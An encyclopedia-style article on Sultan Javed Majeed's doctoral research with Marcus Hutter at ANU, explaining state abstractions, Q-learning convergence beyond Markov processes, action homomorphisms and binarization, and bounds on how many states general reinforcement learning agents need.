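# Sultan Javed Majeed's doctoral research with Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University

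## Majeed's years at ANU and the problem the research began from

Sultan Javed Majeed is a computer scientist who wrote a doctoral thesis at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, supervised by Marcus Hutter. The thesis and related papers are in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Most work in the field assumes that the agent's latest observation contains everything relevant to its next decision. Majeed worked on general reinforcement learning (GRL), in which the environment's behaviour may depend on the whole past. That past keeps growing, so the agent never meets the same one twice. Majeed studied how far a small, fixed set of states can replace the past without much loss of reward.

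### The record at ANU

Majeed's papers give an address in ANU's Research School of Computer Science. No reliable public source gives Majeed's earlier degrees or the date the doctorate began. By the second half of 2017, Majeed was teaching on Hutter's advanced AI course. The course page, Australian National University's *Advanced Topics in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists Majeed as tutor, contact for the theory assignment and lab director. In the labs, groups of five to eight students built a scaled-down version of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a universally intelligent agent. A single program had to learn toy problems such as tic-tac-toe, poker and Pac-Man from experience and reward, without being given the rules.

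The Islamic Development Bank and the Australian Research Council paid for the degree and for Majeed's travel, according to the acknowledgements in Majeed's thesis, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Majeed signed its declaration of original work on 23 August 2021. Hutter had moved from Canberra to DeepMind in London in 2019, according to Hutter's website, *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, but kept an honorary professorship at ANU, and the thesis's title page names Hutter as the supervisor. During the doctorate, Majeed also wrote a Python framework for building agents of the kind the thesis describes and supervised a numerical study by McMahon that became the basis of one chapter.

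ML Anthology's listing *Majeed, Sultan Javed* has four conference papers, all from IJCAI and AAAI, two large general AI conferences. The first was Majeed and Hutter's *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, at IJCAI in 2018. Majeed and Hutter (2018), *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes*, followed later that year, and AAAI published a shorter version in 2019. Samuel Yang-Zhao, also at ANU, co-wrote Hutter, Yang-Zhao and Majeed (2019), *Conditions on Features for Temporal Difference-Like Methods to Converge*, the only one of the four that Majeed left out of the thesis. AAAI accepted Majeed and Hutter (2020), *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, for its 2021 meeting. A preprint, Majeed and Hutter (2021), *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions*,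 followed about four months after the thesis.

| Venue and date | Authors | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| IJCAI 2018 | Majeed and Hutter | A standard learning method, Q-learning, can find the right values even when the states leave out part of the relevant past |
| AAAI 2019 | Majeed and Hutter | An agent can merge similar actions as well as similar pasts and still act almost optimally |
| IJCAI 2019 | Hutter, Yang-Zhao and Majeed | For a wide family of learning methods, grouping states is a safe simplification, while most other choices risk wrong values |
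| AAAI 2021 | Majeed and Hutter | Splitting each action into yes-or-no choices greatly reduces the number of states that suffice |
| ANU thesis, August 2021 | Majeed | One framework, abstraction reinforcement learning, for agents that act through a simplified set of states |
| Preprint, December 2021 | Majeed and Hutter | A different way of grouping pasts lowers the number of states again |

### Agents, histories and states

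At each step, the environment gives the agent an observation, such as a camera image or a board position, and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent responds with an action. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every possible history. The environment is a similar rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's action. Majeed places no further restriction on either rule, so the setting covers almost every decision problem in the literature.

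Even a tiny world has a great many possible histories. With four actions and ten possible combinations of observation and reward, there are 10 histories of length one, 400 of length two and 25.6 million of length five.

The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of future rewards. Since the interaction never ends, that sum could be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps further away counts for about 35 per cent as much, and a smaller γ makes the agent more short-sighted. No reward exceeds 1, so the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

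The optimal Q-value of an action, after a given history, is the expected discounted reward from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that knew these numbers could simply take the action with the highest one. They obey a recursive equation. If h is the history, a the action, r′ the next reward and h′ the history one step later, then

Q(h, a) = the expected value of [ r′ + γ × the largest Q(h′, a′) over all next actions a′ ].

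In the textbook case, the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action alone fix the probabilities of the next state and reward. Chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy is an example. States replace histories in the equation, and the same finite set of states appears on both sides, so a computer can solve it. States also recur, so an agent can learn the probabilities by counting. If it has taken an action 200 times in some state and arrived in a particular next state 50 times, it can estimate the probability of that transition as about a quarter.

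Hutter (2014) points out in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* that when the Bellman equation is written over histories, its right-hand side always refers to a longer history than its left-hand side. No history ever repeats, so an agent that treats every history as a separate case sees each case at most once and has nothing to generalise from.

Suppose a camera reports which of ten squares a rolling ball is in, and an agent must move to catch it. Majeed and Hutter mention a tracking system like this as a case where the latest observation is not enough, because estimating a velocity takes at least two. A ball in square 5 may be rolling left or right, so an agent that uses only the latest position as its state mixes up two situations that call for opposite moves, and more experience will not help. If the agent keeps every position, it has the information it needs, but after a thousand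 steps its state is a sequence of a thousand positions, and that exact sequence will never come up again. The last two positions make a much better state, because they show the ball's direction and speed, and there are only a hundred such pairs, so each recurs often enough for the agent to learn from it.

Taking the last two positions is an example of an abstraction, which maps every history to one of a limited set of states. An abstraction can be more sophisticated than a short memory. Majeed and Hutter give the example of a household robot that has gone through every kitchen cabinet since the morning and uses the shopping list as a state. The list leaves out almost everything the robot saw and keeps what matters for the trip to the shop.

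Before Hutter's paper, researchers usually required an abstraction's states to form an MDP, at least approximately. Hutter proves in the paper that if the states form an MDP exactly, solving it gives the true optimal values and policy. But this condition is demanding because each state must contain enough information to predict the next one, including features of the world that have no bearing on reward. Majeed and Hutter give the example of camera images, where higher resolution means more states because the model has more detail to predict, even if that detail is useless for earning reward.

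### Grouping histories by what they are worth

Hutter proposed dropping the Markov condition in the 2014 paper and again in a 2016 version that Majeed's papers usually cite. For each history, his method, extreme state aggregation (ESA), rounds the optimal Q-value of each available action down to a grid of spacing ε. Histories whose rounded Q-values match for every action share a state.

Suppose there are two actions, γ is 0.9 and ε is 1. ESA maps a history with Q-values of 3.2 and 7.9 to the state (3, 7). It maps a history with 3.6 and 7.1 to the same state, even if the two histories have little in common, and one with 4.1 and 7.5 to (4, 7). Every Q-value lies between 0 and 10, so 11 × 11 = 121 states are enough for any environment with two actions. An abstraction is Q-uniform if it groups histories only when their optimal Q-values agree for every action, exactly or to within ε. ESA is Q-uniform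 by construction.

The resulting states need not form an MDP. Hutter gives a small example in which four situations fall into two states. With γ = 0.9, one situation in the first state gives an immediate reward of about 0.24 and then has an even chance of moving to the second, more valuable state. The other situation in the first state gives no reward but always moves to the second state. The probability of the next state therefore depends on which situation the agent is in, which the state does not specify. Yet both situations have exactly the same value, about 4.74, so the agent does not need to tell them apart to earn reward.

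The agent then "pretends", in Majeed and Hutter's word, that the states are Markovian, although this looks unjustified. For each state and action, it takes a weighted average of the probabilities of the next state and reward over all the histories in that state. These averages define an ordinary MDP, called the surrogate MDP. The surrogate is only a calculating device, because the real environment still depends on the full history. The agent can obtain it without knowing the real environment. Hutter showed that, for a suitable choice of weights, the ordinary counts an agent would keep in an MDP converge to the surrogate's probabilities under fairly weak conditions. It is sufficient that the counts obey a law of large numbers and that the agent keeps trying each action in each state often enough.

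A standard algorithm then solves the surrogate MDP and produces a policy, which gives a best action for every state. To use this policy in the real environment, the agent finds the state that its history maps to and takes the action given for that state.

Hutter's proof that this works first bounds δ, the largest gap between any Q-value in the surrogate and the corresponding true one. One step of lookahead shrinks errors about the future by the factor γ, and averaging over histories whose Q-values differ by at most ε adds at most ε. So δ ≤ γδ + ε, which gives δ ≤ ε/(1 − γ). An agent that chooses actions using these Q-values loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) at any one decision, and summing the discounted losses over all later decisions multiplies this by at most 1/(1 − γ). Its policy therefore falls short of the best possible by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², and is optimal if the Q-values in each group agree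 exactly. The proof doesn't depend on the weights in the average, so the guarantee holds for any weights.

The result is striking, but a useful guarantee needs many more states than the toy grid suggests. With γ = 0.9, the loss can be as large as 200ε. The grid of spacing 1 therefore guarantees nothing, since no policy can lose more than 10. Keeping the loss to 0.1, one per cent of the maximum, requires an ε of 0.0005, which means about 400 million states even with only two actions.

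A bolder grouping, such as putting together all histories that share the same best action, can fail. Hutter's counterexample is simplest when only the immediate reward counts (γ = 0). It has two situations and two actions, α and β. Action α gives a reward of 1/6 in the first situation and 1 in the second, while β gives 0 and 1/2, so α is better in both. But α always leads to the first situation, whereas β leads to either with equal odds. If we merge the two situations into a single state and weight them by how often each action's own policy visits them, α appears to have a value of 1/6 and β 1/4. The optimal policy in the surrogate MDP is then to choose β, which is the wrong action in both situations. Q-uniformity rules out this merger because the two situations differ too much in value.

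Using ESA is also circular, as Hutter acknowledges, because it sorts histories by their optimal Q-values, and an agent that already had those values would not need states or a surrogate. The theorem is best read as showing that a good enough abstraction onto a limited set of states exists for every environment. It is useful to an agent that can search a rich collection of candidate abstractions and has some way of favouring the good ones. Such an agent need not check whether its states are Markovian. Hutter sketched how the search might work but gave no algorithm with guarantees.

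Hutter ended the paper with a list of open problems, several of which became the subject of Majeed's doctorate. One concerned the many agents that learn without estimating a surrogate MDP. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate for each state and action. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it just took slightly towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The existing proofs that these estimates settle on the right values covered MDPs and, as Majeed and Hutter note, Q-uniform abstractions of MDPs with finitely many states. Hutter expected the proofs to extend further but did not prove this.

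ESA merges histories but not actions, so it is of limited help to a robot with thousands of nearly equivalent motor commands. Hutter asked whether an abstraction could also depend on the action, so that an agent might merge actions as well as histories. The number of states was also still a serious obstacle. Each state records a rounded value for every action, so every additional action multiplies the number of possible states. Hutter did not know whether a better treatment of actions would avoid that growth.

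## Learning without the Markov property, 2018 to 2019

The first paper of Majeed's doctorate addressed Hutter's open question about Q-learning. Majeed and Hutter proved that Q-learning's estimates can converge to the true optimal Q-values even when the states are not Markovian, and worked out what the states must satisfy instead.

### The 2018 convergence theorem

Suppose the agent is in state s, takes action a, receives reward r′ and arrives in state s′. Q-learning keeps its estimates in a table and changes one entry:

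q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α × [ r′ + γ × the largest q(s′, a′) over all actions a′ − q(s, a) ].

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. If the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 5 and γ is 0.9, the target is 5.5. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves from 4 to 4.15.

The theorem's main condition is exact Q-uniformity, with no tolerance ε. Majeed and Hutter call a process that meets this condition a Q-value uniform decision process (QDP). In a QDP, histories that share a state may still have different next-state probabilities, and these probabilities may drift over time. QDPs include every MDP and many processes that are not MDPs.

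The other assumptions are familiar from proofs about MDPs. Rewards must be bounded. The learning rates for each state and action must add up to infinity, so that the agent never stops learning, while their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the noise dies away. A rate of 1/n at the nth visit satisfies both conditions. Finally, the state-process must be ergodic, meaning that the agent can always get back to every state. This applies only to the abstract states. No history ever recurs, but the state "square 4, then square 5" in the rolling-ball example recurs at the end of different histories. Majeed and Hutter state the assumption for every policy, but add that their result holds as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, however it otherwise chooses its actions.

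The standard proof for MDPs uses an operator F, which takes a table of estimates and returns the expected target for each entry. In an MDP, F is the same at every step. Here the expectation depends on the history h, so each history has its own operator F_h, and the agent meets each of them at most once. The proof nevertheless goes through, for three reasons:

- The target that the agent actually sees differs from the expected one only by noise, which averages zero and has a bounded variance.
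- Every F_h is a contraction. If we apply it to two different tables, the rewards cancel and the largest gap between the tables shrinks by at least the factor γ.
- Every F_h leaves the table of optimal Q-values unchanged. This is where Q-uniformity comes in. The Bellman equation holds for histories, and if the optimal values depend on a history only through its state, the same equation holds with states in place of histories.

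If the largest error in the table is 5 and γ is 0.9, the expected target is within 4.5 of the true value, whichever history the agent has reached. The operator keeps changing, but every version moves the estimates towards the same point at the same rate. Majeed and Hutter could therefore use an existing theorem by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, which allows the operator to vary from step to step.

### Two environments that are not Markovian

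Majeed and Hutter first tested the theorem on Hutter's example of four situations that fall into two states. The agent has only one action, so it only estimates values. With γ = 0.9, the process works as follows.

| Observation | State | Reward | Next observation | Optimal Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.24 | 01 or 10, with even odds | 4.74 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 01 | 4.74 |
| 01 | 1 | 0.76 | 00 or 11, with even odds | 5.26 |
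| 11 | 1 | 1 | 00 | 5.26 |

The chance of staying in state 0 is 1/2 after observation 00 and zero after observation 10, but the rewards offset this difference. After 00, the value is 0.24 + 0.9 × (half of 5.26 + half of 4.74), and after 10 it is 0 + 0.9 × 5.26. Both equal γ/(1 − γ²), or about 4.74. Both observations in state 1 have a value of 1/(1 − γ²), or about 5.26. Majeed and Hutter started Q-learning from estimates of 8 and 3, and the estimates, averaged over 40 runs, converged to the correct values.

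This example has an underlying finite MDP, so a 2006 result by Li, Walsh and Littman already covered it. The other example has no such MDP. An agent enters one of two keys, x or y, at each step. It is in state 0 at the start or after an accepted key, in state 1 after one rejection, and in state 2 after two or more rejections in a row. The right key is x in states 0 and 1 and y in state 2. A wrong key always fails, while the right key succeeds with a probability equal to the share of keys accepted so far or 0.01, whichever is higher, so the agent's whole past affects what happens next.

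The reward also depends on the past, in a way that exactly cancels the effect of p. In state 0, the right key earns 3 − γ − 2γp. If p is 0.5, that is 1.2 now and an expected 1.8 from later steps. If p is 0.01, it is about 2.08 now and 0.92 later. The total is 3 either way. The right key is worth 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, again whatever the history. Over 50 runs that started from a table of zeros, Q-learning learned the values. (The paper lists the wrong key in state 0 as worth −2, but its own rewards give −2.1, which leaves the best action unchanged.)

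The example proves that Q-learning can succeed in an environment that has infinitely many underlying states and keeps changing. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Majeed and Hutter chose the rewards to make the values equal.

### Whether the condition is necessary

Majeed and Hutter also describe Q-uniformity as necessary, and QDPs as the largest class in which Q-learning can converge. They argue that if two histories in one state have different optimal Q-values for the same action, a table with one entry for that state and action cannot hold both. This is correct, but it only rules out convergence to the optimal Q-values, and the estimates may still converge to other values.

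In *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, Kara and Yüksel (2023) proved that Q-learning converges if, for each state and action, the long-run average cost and the frequencies of the next states approach fixed limits. The states need not be Q-uniform. The estimates converge to the Q-values of a surrogate MDP defined by these limits and weighted by the agent's own exploration.

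That MDP's best policy can be a poor one in the real environment. In an example from Kara and Yüksel, each attempt to repair a machine costs 1, and each step with the machine broken costs 1.5. A hidden fault breaks the machine and makes any repair fail while it lasts. The fault persists from one step to the next with probability 0.6. If the state records only whether the machine is working now, Q-learning converges, and the agent learns to repair the machine as soon as it breaks, when the fault is probably still present. If the state also includes the previous step, the agent learns to repair the machine only after it has been broken for two steps. This lowers the discounted cost from about 1.66 to 1.59, although these states are not Markovian either.

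Q-uniformity isn't necessary for finding the best policy either, at least with a small change to the algorithm. In *Commit to the Bit*, Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026) consider a corridor whose cells all look the same to the agent. The agent gets a reward of −1 for each cell it enters and a reward equal to the corridor's length when it exits at the far end. In a corridor of ten cells, the first cell has a value of 1 and the last has a value of 10, so the grouping is far from Q-uniform, but the best policy is still to keep going right. Ordinary Q-learning made no progress in their simulations, even in very short corridors.

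Eberhard and colleagues' version, Committed Q-learning, picks an action when the agent enters a group of states and keeps to it until the agent sees something different. An agent that goes right through all ten cells loses 1 on each of nine moves for every reward of 10. Its estimate for the corridor settles at 1, the value of the first cell, which is the number it needs when deciding whether to enter. They prove that the method finds the best memoryless policy under a condition they call rewire-robustness, which is strictly weaker than Q-uniformity. Roughly, if we change the states through which the agent enters a group, a policy that is best in the changed environment must also be best in the original. Their proof covers finite environments in which every episode ends, whereas Majeed and Hutter allow infinitely many underlying states and an interaction that never ends.

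### When the values agree only approximately

Few useful abstractions group histories whose values agree exactly. Even a small mismatch breaks the 2018 proof, because the operators no longer share a fixed point. Majeed and Hutter left the case of approximate agreement open. They had reason to be cautious, because Baird had shown in 1995 that Q-learning can diverge with function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable weights. Approximate grouping is a special case of function approximation.

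Kara (2026) answers much of the question in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*. Kara finds that Q-learning can fail to converge when its estimates are weighted sums of fixed features, as it can in MDPs. One exception is when each feature only marks whether the agent is in a particular cell of a grid. The method is then ordinary Q-learning on grouped states, and it converges if the long-run averages settle.

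We can combine this with Hutter's bound from 2014, which holds for a surrogate MDP with any weights. If the groups are Q-uniform to within ε and the averages settle, the estimates end up within ε/(1 − γ) of the true values. With γ = 0.9, that is 10ε. Unlike the exact theorem, the combined result gives no guarantee for environments whose averages never settle.

Another bound on the error depends on how well the states predict what happens next. In *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning*, Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2023) study agents that update a compact internal state after each observation, as a recurrent neural network does. They prove that Q-learning converges for a finite set of such states. The error in its limit is at most 1/(1 − γ) times a sum of two terms, one for mispredicted rewards and one for mispredicted next states.

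This bound is useful because an agent can measure its prediction errors and train its network to reduce them. Seyedsalehi and colleagues trained an agent this way and found that it learned better than R2D2, a strong existing method. But accurate prediction is a stricter requirement than Q-uniformity. In the four-observation example, the bound allows an error of about 3.2, although the true error is zero.

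In all these results, the abstraction determines what Q-learning converges to. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) makes the abstraction adjustable. It proves that soft Q-learning, a variant that replaces the maximum in the update with a smoother function, converges for every setting of the rule that builds the agent's state. An outer loop can then compare settings by the limits they lead to. Rewire-robustness still has no approximate version, and Eberhard and colleagues list finding one as an open problem.

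### Merging actions as well as histories

Majeed and Hutter next took up Hutter's question about actions. Their second paper of 2018 concerns homomorphisms, which map each history-action pair to a pair of an abstract state and an abstract action. The agent solves a surrogate MDP over the abstract states and actions. To act, it picks the best abstract action and carries out any real action that maps to it. Majeed and Hutter require the abstract state to depend only on the history, because otherwise the agent's current state would depend on the action it was about to take.

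They illustrate the idea with a grid in which an agent has to reach the top right corner. It can move up, down, left or right, and receives a small penalty at each step and a large reward at the target. The grid is almost symmetrical about a diagonal, so going up on one side is much like going right on the other. Merging each state with its mirror image cuts the number of states roughly in half. Earlier researchers had justified the merger by the similar rewards and transitions on the two sides.

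Majeed and Hutter then break that similarity without changing the values. In one cell, going up leads to a cell with value 3.74 and going down leads to one with value 3.01. They swap the two destinations, so that "up" now moves the agent down. To keep the Q-values of both actions the same, they add 0.73γ to the reward for "up" and subtract the same amount from the reward for "down". If we do this in many cells, an abstraction that requires similar rewards and transitions needs about as many states as the original grid, while one that compares Q-values still needs only half as many. Like the key-entry example, this construction shows that such environments exist, but not how common they are.

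The paper gives guarantees for three kinds of homomorphism. The table shows the results for optimal values and policies, with rewards between 0 and 1.

| What the merged pairs share | Largest error in the values | Largest loss from using the abstract policy |
|---|---|---|
| The same probabilities of next state and reward (MDP homomorphism) | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal Q-values within ε (Q-uniform) | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 4ε/(1 − γ)² |
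| The value of the best action within ε (V-uniform), plus a condition on the weights | 3(ε + ε_B)/(1 − γ)² | No general bound |

The Q-uniform result is the most useful. It holds for any weights in the surrogate MDP, and if the Q-values agree exactly, there is no loss even though the abstract process is not Markovian. The bounds are twice those for grouping histories alone. With γ = 0.9, the loss can reach 400ε, so keeping it within 0.1 requires an ε of 0.00025 or less. But grouping actions as well lets a robot treat thousands of nearly equivalent motor commands as one.

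V-uniform homomorphisms can merge more, because they compare only each history's value under its best action. But two histories with the same value may have different best actions, and the surrogate MDP may then average good actions with bad ones. The extra condition limits this. When the weights are used to translate the surrogate's optimal abstract policy into probabilities over real actions, the average Q-value under those probabilities must be within ε_B of the best available in every history.

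Even then, the theorem bounds only the error in the values. The policy has a guarantee only when ε and ε_B are both zero, in which case the best real action in every history maps to the best abstract action. Whether the condition holds also depends on the weights, and therefore on how the agent gathers its experience. Majeed and Hutter leave open how to choose the weights and how an agent might discover a good homomorphism for itself.

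### Which features are safe

Many systems simplify a large set of states by describing each one with numerical features instead of grouping them. They then estimate a state's value as a weighted sum of its features. In the 2019 IJCAI paper, Hutter and colleagues asked which features let a learning method find the right weights. They returned to ordinary MDPs, with a continuous range of states and a fixed policy that the agent only has to evaluate.

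Their analysis covers what they call natural algorithms, which include TD(λ), a standard method for learning the values of a policy, and several of its relatives. These algorithms search for an estimate that satisfies the Bellman equation after projection. One step of lookahead usually produces a function that no weighted sum of the features can match, so the algorithm replaces it with one that the features can express. This projection discards information. Two environments with different values can be indistinguishable afterwards, and the algorithm then cannot determine which weights are correct, even if the features can represent the true values exactly.

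Hutter and colleagues prove that natural algorithms avoid the problem if and only if every non-zero weighted sum of the features has flat extrema, meaning that it reaches its maximum and its minimum over whole regions that the agent visits with positive probability. Suppose the state is a position between 0 and 1 and the only feature is the position itself. The feature reaches its maximum only at the point 1, so the condition fails. If we instead cut the line into ten equal intervals and give each its own weight, every weighted sum is constant within each interval. It then reaches its maximum and minimum over whole intervals, so the condition holds as long as the agent visits every interval.

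Grouping states is therefore safe for all natural algorithms, but most other features are not. A particular algorithm can still converge with other features if its projection concentrates on the regions where the weighted sums are at their extremes. Hutter and colleagues give an example with sloping features that level off at the top.

The negative half of the theorem applies to the class of algorithms as a whole, so a particular method may do better. TD(λ), for instance, converges with sloping features if the agent learns about the policy it is following. The known failures arise when the agent follows one policy and learns about another, as in Q-learning. Failure also becomes less likely as the discount factor γ falls. Emphatic TD, which changes how much each state counts, is outside the class.

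The positive result is also limited because it assumes that the features can represent the true values exactly. When states are grouped, all the states in a group must therefore have the same value under the policy, much as Q-uniformity requires them to have the same optimal Q-values. Hutter and colleagues left open whether their analysis extends to values that the features can only approximate.

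## How few states are enough, 2020 to 2021

Hutter had asked whether a better treatment of actions could slow the growth in the number of states under extreme state aggregation (ESA), and the question was still open. Merging similar actions, as a homomorphism does, helps only if many of the actions are similar. In their AAAI 2021 paper, Majeed and Hutter found a method that works for any finite set of actions, even if every action does something different.

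### Why the first bound is so large

If |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, Hutter's bound is

|S| ≤ ( 2 / (ε(1 − γ)³) )^|A|.

Here ε is the largest loss of value we will accept from the agent's policy. (Hutter's own formula has a 3 in place of the 2 because it includes an unnecessary grid point, which Majeed and Hutter leave out.) The formula does not depend on the environment, so a sharper camera or a more complicated world does not raise the bound.

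The exponent is the number of actions, because the grid of rounded Q-values has one dimension per action. To keep the loss within ε, ESA needs a grid spacing of ε(1 − γ)²/2, which divides each dimension into 2/(ε(1 − γ)³) intervals. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, each dimension has 20,000 intervals, so the bound for 16 actions is 20,000¹⁶, or about 6.6 × 10⁶⁸ states.

### Choosing an action one bit at a time

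Action binarization replaces a single choice among, say, 16 actions with four yes-or-no choices. Each action gets a code of d bits, and the codes can be assigned in any order. If the number of actions is not a power of two, some actions get more than one code. With five actions and three bits, for example, the fifth action can take four of the eight codes. For a continuous action, such as the speed of a motor, the agent can choose the digits of a binary fraction, and each further digit of precision takes one more yes-or-no choice.

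A layer of software sits between the agent and the environment and stores each bit the agent sends. After every bit except the last, it returns a dummy observation, usually a repeat of the most recent real one, with a reward of zero. Once it has all d bits, it looks up the action, carries it out in the environment and passes the real observation and reward back to the agent.

Since d small steps now replace one, the discount factor must also change. Majeed and Hutter set it to λ = γ^(1/d), so that d small steps discount a reward by exactly γ. With γ = 0.9 and four bits, λ is about 0.974. If the agent applied 0.9 to every bit, a reward one real step further away would count for 66 per cent as much instead of 90 per cent.

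Suppose there are four actions with codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, and their Q-values are 5, 7, 6 and 2. With two bits, λ is about 0.949. The Q-value of each first bit is λ times the best Q-value still reachable after it. For 0 this is 0.949 × 7, or about 6.64, and for 1 it is 0.949 × 6, or about 5.69, so the agent chooses 0. The second bit then has the original Q-values, 5 for 0 and 7 for 1, so the agent chooses 1. This gives 01, the best of the four actions.

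Majeed and Hutter prove that this works in every environment. Before the first bit, all values are λ^(d−1) times the original ones, because the next real reward arrives d − 1 small steps later. A policy within λ^(d−1)ε of the best value in the binarized environment is therefore within ε of the best value in the original.

Binarization can also preserve the Markov property. If the original environment is an MDP, the binarized one is too, provided the layer adds the bits sent so far to each dummy observation. If it merely repeated the last observation, the agent could not tell from it how many bits it had already sent. Adding the bits enlarges the set of states. With 16 actions, each original state becomes 15, and a table of Q-values needs 30 entries per original state instead of 16, so any gain has to come from the simpler choice at each step. Majeed and Hutter expect Q-learning to benefit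 when the number of actions is huge, but they leave this for others to demonstrate.

### The bound after binarization

ESA does not need those extra states. The binarized environment is simply another environment whose behaviour depends on history, and it has only two actions. Hutter's bound applies to it directly, with λ in place of γ and a smaller permitted loss ε′ = λ^(d−1)ε:

|S| ≤ ( 2 / (ε′(1 − λ)³) )² = 4 / (ε′²(1 − λ)⁶).

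Two inequalities bring back the original quantities. First, λ^(d−1) is at least γ, so ε′ is at least γε. Second, 1 − λ is at least (1 − γ)/(d + 1 − γ), which is roughly the original 1 − γ shared out among the d bits. Substituting both, with d = log₂|A|, and rounding up gives Majeed and Hutter's bound:

|S| ≤ 4⌈1 − γ + log₂|A|⌉⁶ / (γ²ε²(1 − γ)⁶),

where |A| includes any spare codes. The number of actions has moved from the exponent into a logarithm, which Majeed and Hutter call a double-exponential improvement.

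With 16 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the numerator is 4 × 5⁶ = 62,500 and the denominator is 8.1 × 10⁻⁹, so the bound is about 7.7 × 10¹² states. The finer time scale increases the number of intervals per dimension from 20,000 to about 1.2 million, but the grid now has two dimensions instead of 16.

This is still far too many states to tabulate. An agent that sent a thousand bits per second would need more than 240 years to visit each state once. Majeed and Hutter warn that any reasonable choice of γ and ε gives a huge bound. But the bound is a worst case over all environments, and a particular environment may use very few of the cells. Hutter's example with four observations needs only two states.

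### Recording less about each action

Hutter had hoped for a much smaller set of states without any binarization. In the 2014 paper, he considered states that record only the best action and its rounded value, so the number of states would grow only in proportion to |A|. He left open whether the resulting policy would be close to optimal, and Jan Leike soon found a counterexample.

The difficulty is with actions that are nearly the best after one history and terrible after another. Suppose two histories are both worth 5, with the same best action α. Action β is worth 4.99 after the first history and nothing after the second. If the agent has mostly tried β after the first history, the surrogate MDP gives β an average value close to 4.99. A small rounding error elsewhere can make β look better than α. The agent will then take β after the second history too and lose 5.

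In the December 2021 preprint, Majeed and Hutter solve this by adding one more item to the state. Two histories may share a state only if they agree on:

- the value of the best action, to within a tolerance w
- which action is optimal
- the set of all actions whose Q-values are within a certain margin of the best.

In the example, β is near-optimal after the first history but not after the second, so the two histories map to different states.

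The margin has to cover every possible error in the surrogate MDP's values. Majeed and Hutter show that the surrogate's Q-values differ from the weighted averages of the true ones by at most 2γw/(1 − γ), which is 18w when γ = 0.9. The best action's value may therefore be up to 18w too low in the surrogate, and a bad action's up to 18w too high. The values of histories in the same state may also differ by up to w. Majeed and Hutter set the margin at the sum of these, 37w. An action outside the set is more than 37w worse than the best in every history that shares the state, so it can never be optimal in the surrogate. Each decision then loses at most 37w, and the policy as a whole at most 370w.

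To keep the loss to 0.1, w must be about 0.00027, which divides the range of values into 37,000 intervals. There are 16 possible optimal actions and 2¹⁵ possible sets of near-optimal actions among the other 15. Multiplying these three numbers gives about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ states, compared with 6.6 × 10⁶⁸ for ESA. ESA needs more states because it records one of 20,000 intervals for every action, while the new abstraction records a single value and a yes or no for each action. In general, the bound is of order ε⁻¹(1 − γ)⁻² · A · 2^A, where A is the number of actions. It still grows exponentially with A, but each additional action now only slightly more than doubles it.

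This result came too late for the thesis. In August 2021, Majeed could only conjecture that an abstraction of this kind would work, after finding no counterexample in a search of randomly generated MDPs. The conjectured bound grew as 2^A, and the bound in the December theorem has an extra factor of A.

Binarization reduces the number further. With only two choices at each step, the state records the value, which bit is better and whether the other bit is nearly as good. That makes four combinations for each interval of values, and the bound becomes

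|S| ≤ 16(⌈log₂A⌉ + 1 − γ)³ / (γε(1 − γ)²),

which is of order ε⁻¹(1 − γ)⁻² · log³A.

The two papers define ε differently, so their powers of (1 − γ) are not directly comparable. In the AAAI paper, ε is the loss itself. In the December preprint, it is the loss as a fraction of the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), so a loss of 0.1 with γ = 0.9 means ε = 0.01. On the December scale, binarization improves the factor from (1 − γ)⁻⁴ to (1 − γ)⁻². The preprint gives the older bound with its unconverted power of −6, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. On the AAAI scale, the new bound has a power of −3, the target Majeed and Hutter had named in the earlier paper.

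The table applies all four bounds to the same problem, with γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 0.1.

| What the state records | 16 actions | 1,024 actions |
|---|---|---|
| A rounded Q-value for every action (ESA) | 6.6 × 10⁶⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁴⁴⁰⁴ |
| A rounded Q-value for each value of the next bit (binarized ESA) | 7.7 × 10¹² | 8.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| The best value, the optimal action and the near-optimal actions | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ | 3.4 × 10³¹⁵ |
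| The same three items for the next bit | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁸ |

Only the last row has numbers that an ordinary computer can handle. A table with two Q-values for each of 12 million states fits easily in a laptop's memory, and an agent sending a thousand bits per second could in principle visit all the states in about three and a half hours. The bound still rises steeply for more far-sighted agents. With γ = 0.99 and the same tolerance of one per cent, an agent with 16 actions needs up to about a billion states.

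### How much work the abstraction does

In both papers, Majeed and Hutter raise the possibility of a bound that grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions but does not need binarization. A simple example rules this out, at least if the state alone determines the agent's action. Suppose that at each step an environment shows one of A symbols at random and gives a reward of 1 only for the action that matches it. If two symbols share a state, the agent acts the same way after both, so after at least one of them it chooses the wrong action at least half the time. Keeping the loss below 0.5 therefore requires at least A states.

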